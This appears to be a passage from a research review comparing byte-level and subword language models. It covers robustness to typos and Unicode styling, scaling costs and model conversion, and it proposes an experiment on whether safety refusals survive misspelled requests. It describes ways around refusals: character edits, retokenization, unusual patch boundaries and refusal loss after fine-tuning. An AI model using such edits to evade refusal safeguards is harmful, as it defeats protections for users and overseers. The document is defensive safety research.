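The patch boundaries may explain part of the problem. Bao and colleagues found that their boundary predictor relied heavily on spaces and consistently ended patches just before them. Adding a space after every letter made each letter its own patch, and removing spaces took away the predictor's usual cue. A penalty for cutting at spaces reduced the damage from altered text, but accuracy on unaltered text fell from 72.9% to 58.5%. So an edit can change the units that reach the large transformer, much as it changes the tokens in a subword model.

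Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models from scratch, one that reads bytes and 13 that use different subword tokenizers. These models isolate the effect of bytes better than converted models do, because converted models start from subword models. The researchers measured the share of its accuracy that each model lost on altered text.

| Input to the model | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise, including typos | Unicode styling | Average of all categories |
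|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 4% | 14% | 53% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 tokenizer | 11% | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| TokenMonster tokenizer | 8% | 10% | 51% | 17% |
| XGLM tokenizer | 10% | 12% | 11% | 22% |

The byte-level model had the best result of any model on English spelling and grammar errors, but little advantage over the model with Llama's tokenizer on English noise. The model with TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with only 32,000 entries, did better on average than the byte-level model. TokenMonster limits how many token sequences can represent the same word, and the researchers suggest this consistency makes the model more robust. If so, a developer might gain some of the same benefit without switching to bytes.

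Reading bytes barely helped with Unicode styling, which replaces plain letters with variants such as circled ones. A plain Latin letter is one byte in UTF-8, but its styled version takes three or four, so the byte sequences are quite different. XGLM's tokenizer did far better because it applies NFKC, the normalization procedure described in the previous section.

### Costs and scaling

Whether byte-level models scale better than subword models depends on what researchers hold equal. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained many models of both kinds with one position per symbol, and fitted their results to the formula

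$$L(M, V) = E + A M^{-\alpha} + B V^{-\beta}$$

L is the loss per byte of text, M is the training computation per symbol, and V is the number of bytes of training text. The other letters are fitted constants. Larger models and more text both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns.

Byte models had lower loss than subword models with the same number of parameters, but higher loss when both used the same amount of training computation. A byte model does more computation on each word than a subword model of the same size because the word takes up more positions. Running the subword model's layers four times for each token closed most of the gap, so much of the byte model's advantage seems to come from the extra computation.

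The byte models in the comparison also had help from learned embeddings for short byte sequences and from an early training phase that averaged neighbouring symbols. The subword models had neither, so the results reflect the complete training recipe, not the effect of byte input alone.

Training on compressed text helps more as models grow. In experiments by Zheng, Li and colleagues, the version trained mostly on tokens solved 12.2% of the problems in one programming benchmark at 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 17.7% for the subword model. At 14 billion parameters, it solved 30.5%, compared with 29.3% for the subword model and 24.4% for the byte-only model.

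A byte-level model with one position per byte is also slow to run. Zhang, Tong and colleagues found that their 27B model generated Chinese text at about a quarter of the original model's speed and took 6.5 times as long to process a prompt of 64,000 bytes. Grouping bytes into patches recovers much of the speed. Bolmo generates text faster than the original Olmo 3 once its patches average about 6.6 bytes, though larger patches reduce accuracy.

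Patches may also make it harder for a model to work with individual letters. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained small 24-layer models from scratch, then gave them further training that included CUTE tasks.

| Design | CUTE score | Speed when generating |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer works on bytes | 76.6 | 1.00 |
| Half the layers work on words, near the end | 71.5 | 1.45 |
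| Most layers work on words, similar to Bolmo and BLT | 54.9 | 1.87 |
| Subword tokens | 39.7 | 3.62 |

In a smaller set of models, attention mattered most. A model with attention between bytes in every layer averaged 44.0, even though most of its MLPs worked on whole words. The reverse arrangement averaged only 2.6. Manipulating letters is a different skill from recognizing a misspelled word, but both require the model to compare letters within a word. A safety test on one byte-level design may therefore be weak evidence about another.

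### Retokenization without a vocabulary

If a model has one position per byte, every string has exactly one valid sequence of symbols. Retokenization, which caused unsafe replies in OLMo-2, is therefore impossible. Safety training on a prompt also covers the only form in which the model can receive that exact string. Consistency training would still be useful for misspellings, but not for alternative tokenizations, since none would exist.

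A byte-level model that groups bytes into patches can divide "table" in any of 16 ways, because no vocabulary rules any of them out. The model normally sets its own patch boundaries, so an ordinary user can't choose them directly. Someone running the model can, as Bao and colleagues did in some tests by supplying the original tokenizer's boundaries. No one seems to have measured whether unusual boundaries weaken refusal.

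Byte-level models should also have far fewer glitch tokens. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so a model learns nothing about them, but they can't appear in ordinary text either. A model with extra embeddings for short byte sequences might have a milder version of the problem if some of those sequences were rare in training.

### Misspelled requests in a byte-level model

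A byte-level model still has to work out what a misspelled word means. It has to assemble every word from bytes, including common words that a subword model would receive as a single token.

Wang and colleagues found signs of this assembly in a byte model with 1 billion parameters. When the model copied a phrase with no spaces, attention in the middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, as if the model had collected each word's information there. When the researchers averaged the vectors within each group of about four bytes and ran 7 of the 28 layers on the shortened sequence, performance on other tasks stayed close to normal. The model had evidently formed larger units by itself, much as subword models do at the last piece of a split word.

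This constant practice might make a byte model better at reconstructing misspelled words. "Tabel" shares most of its bytes with "table", and a misspelled dangerous word would overlap with its correct spelling in the same way, so the model might also give the two a similar harmfulness signal. If so, a refusal learned from correctly spelled requests would carry over more easily to misspelled ones.

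A model that reads misspellings better can also answer misspelled harmful requests better. Mismatched generalization doesn't depend on a tokenizer, and a byte-level model trained on the same public safety data would probably also lack training on misspelled requests. Reading misspellings better would help only if the model also recognized the harm and refused because of it.

The robustness of Jigsaw's classifier offers some support for the optimistic view, but it can't show whether a chat model that detects harm will refuse the request.

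Aleph Alpha's models are probably the best candidates for a first test. Aleph Alpha fine-tuned them on data that included harmless responses and "safety and robustness subsets", then used preference training intended to make them answer safely. It has released the weights, so outside researchers could measure how often the models refuse ordinary and misspelled requests. A comparison with Llama 3.1 would be hard to interpret, though, because the models differ in safety training as well as inputs.

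### What converted models may inherit

A converted model may keep some of the original's weaknesses with misspelled text. Bolmo, for example, may do so because it still uses the original model's subword embeddings. At each byte, it adds the embedding of the longest vocabulary entry that ends there. With the toy vocabulary, the entries would be as follows.

| Position | "table" | "tabel" |
|---|---|---|
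| 1 | t | t |
| 2 | ta | ta |
| 3 | b | b |
| 4 | bl | e |
| 5 | table | l |

With the correct spelling, the last byte brings in the embedding for the whole word, but with the misspelling it brings in only the embedding for "l". The model still receives all the letters, but it loses a strong cue to the word's meaning, as a subword model does. Minixhofer and colleagues report that a larger encoder could generally replace these embeddings, so conversion doesn't have to introduce this weakness.

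Bolmo can also inherit behaviour from later training. The researchers took a version of Olmo 3 with extra training in following instructions and calculated how its weights differed from those of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Bolmo}} + (\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Adding this difference to the matching layers of Bolmo raised its score on an instruction-following test from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the trained subword model's 66.9%. A developer could presumably transfer safety training in the same way, but the researchers transferred only instruction-following training, so it isn't known whether refusal would transfer. Any refusals that did transfer would have developed on canonical tokens, so they might fail on misspellings as they did in the source model.

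It is also unclear how well the 27B conversion preserved refusals. The byte model learned from conversations written entirely by the original Qwen. If few of them contained harmful requests, it would have had little practice at refusing in its new input format. It might still refuse because its inner layers came from the original, or it might have lost some of this behaviour during training, as OLMo-2 did after fine-tuning on harmless everyday tasks. Outsiders can't yet check because Zhang, Tong and colleagues have not released the model's weights.

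### A matched experiment

The clearest test would be to train a subword model and a byte-level model from scratch on the same text, with identical safety training. The models from Altıntaş and colleagues are a good template, but they have only about a billion parameters and no chat training. They were also trained on equal numbers of symbols (tokens or bytes), so the byte-level model was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and the one with Gemma's tokenizer on 471. A safety comparison would need models that have learned the same information, since a model can't misuse information it never learned. Running the experiment twice, once with equal text and once with equal computation, would show whether the result depends on which is held equal.

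Researchers would train two versions of each model to refuse harmful requests, one using only correctly spelled requests and the other also using misspelled requests, both harmful and harmless. Both kinds of model would learn from the same replies. Researchers would then test all the versions on new harmful and harmless requests about matching topics, with and without the same character edits. They should choose the edits in advance, because searching for edits that work against one model would put that model at a disadvantage.

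The main outcome would be the harm gap Δ between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. The effect of byte input is the difference between how much of this gap each model loses:

$$I = (\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{edited}})_{\text{subword}} - (\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{edited}})_{\text{byte}}$$

If misspellings reduce the subword model's gap from 80 to 50 points and the byte model's from 80 to 65, then I is 15 points in favour of bytes. This calculation combines eight refusal rates, so it needs a large test set. With 200 requests per rate, the standard error could be as high as 10 points, and an effect of 15 could easily be chance. With 2,000, it would be at most about 3.2 points. Researchers would also need several training runs, since consistency-trained models varied noticeably between runs.

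The researchers should score the content of replies as well as measure refusal rates, and exclude degenerate text, which may be more common in byte models. Before further training, 46% of the 27B model's answers contained repeated phrases. The researchers could also check whether each model understood the misspelled words by asking about the same words in harmless contexts.

If the byte model understood the edited requests and kept much more of its harm gap than the subword model after ordinary safety training, the subword vocabulary would be an important cause of the failures. If both models lost similar amounts of the gap and recovered after training on misspelled requests, the lack of such requests in the safety data would be the better explanation. Harmfulness probes at the end of the instruction could then show whether the added training had improved recognition of harm or the step from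 recognition to refusal.

A smaller experiment could use a single model. The token-trained model from Zheng, Li and colleagues accepts either tokens or bytes, so researchers could give it the same request in both forms without changing any weights. They would first have to train this code model, using only tokens, to chat and to refuse harmful requests. In the original experiments, knowledge transferred well from tokens to bytes but poorly from bytes to tokens. If the model interpreted harmful requests correctly in bytes but refused them less often than in tokens, that would be direct evidence that refusal can transfer to a new input format less well than comprehension does.
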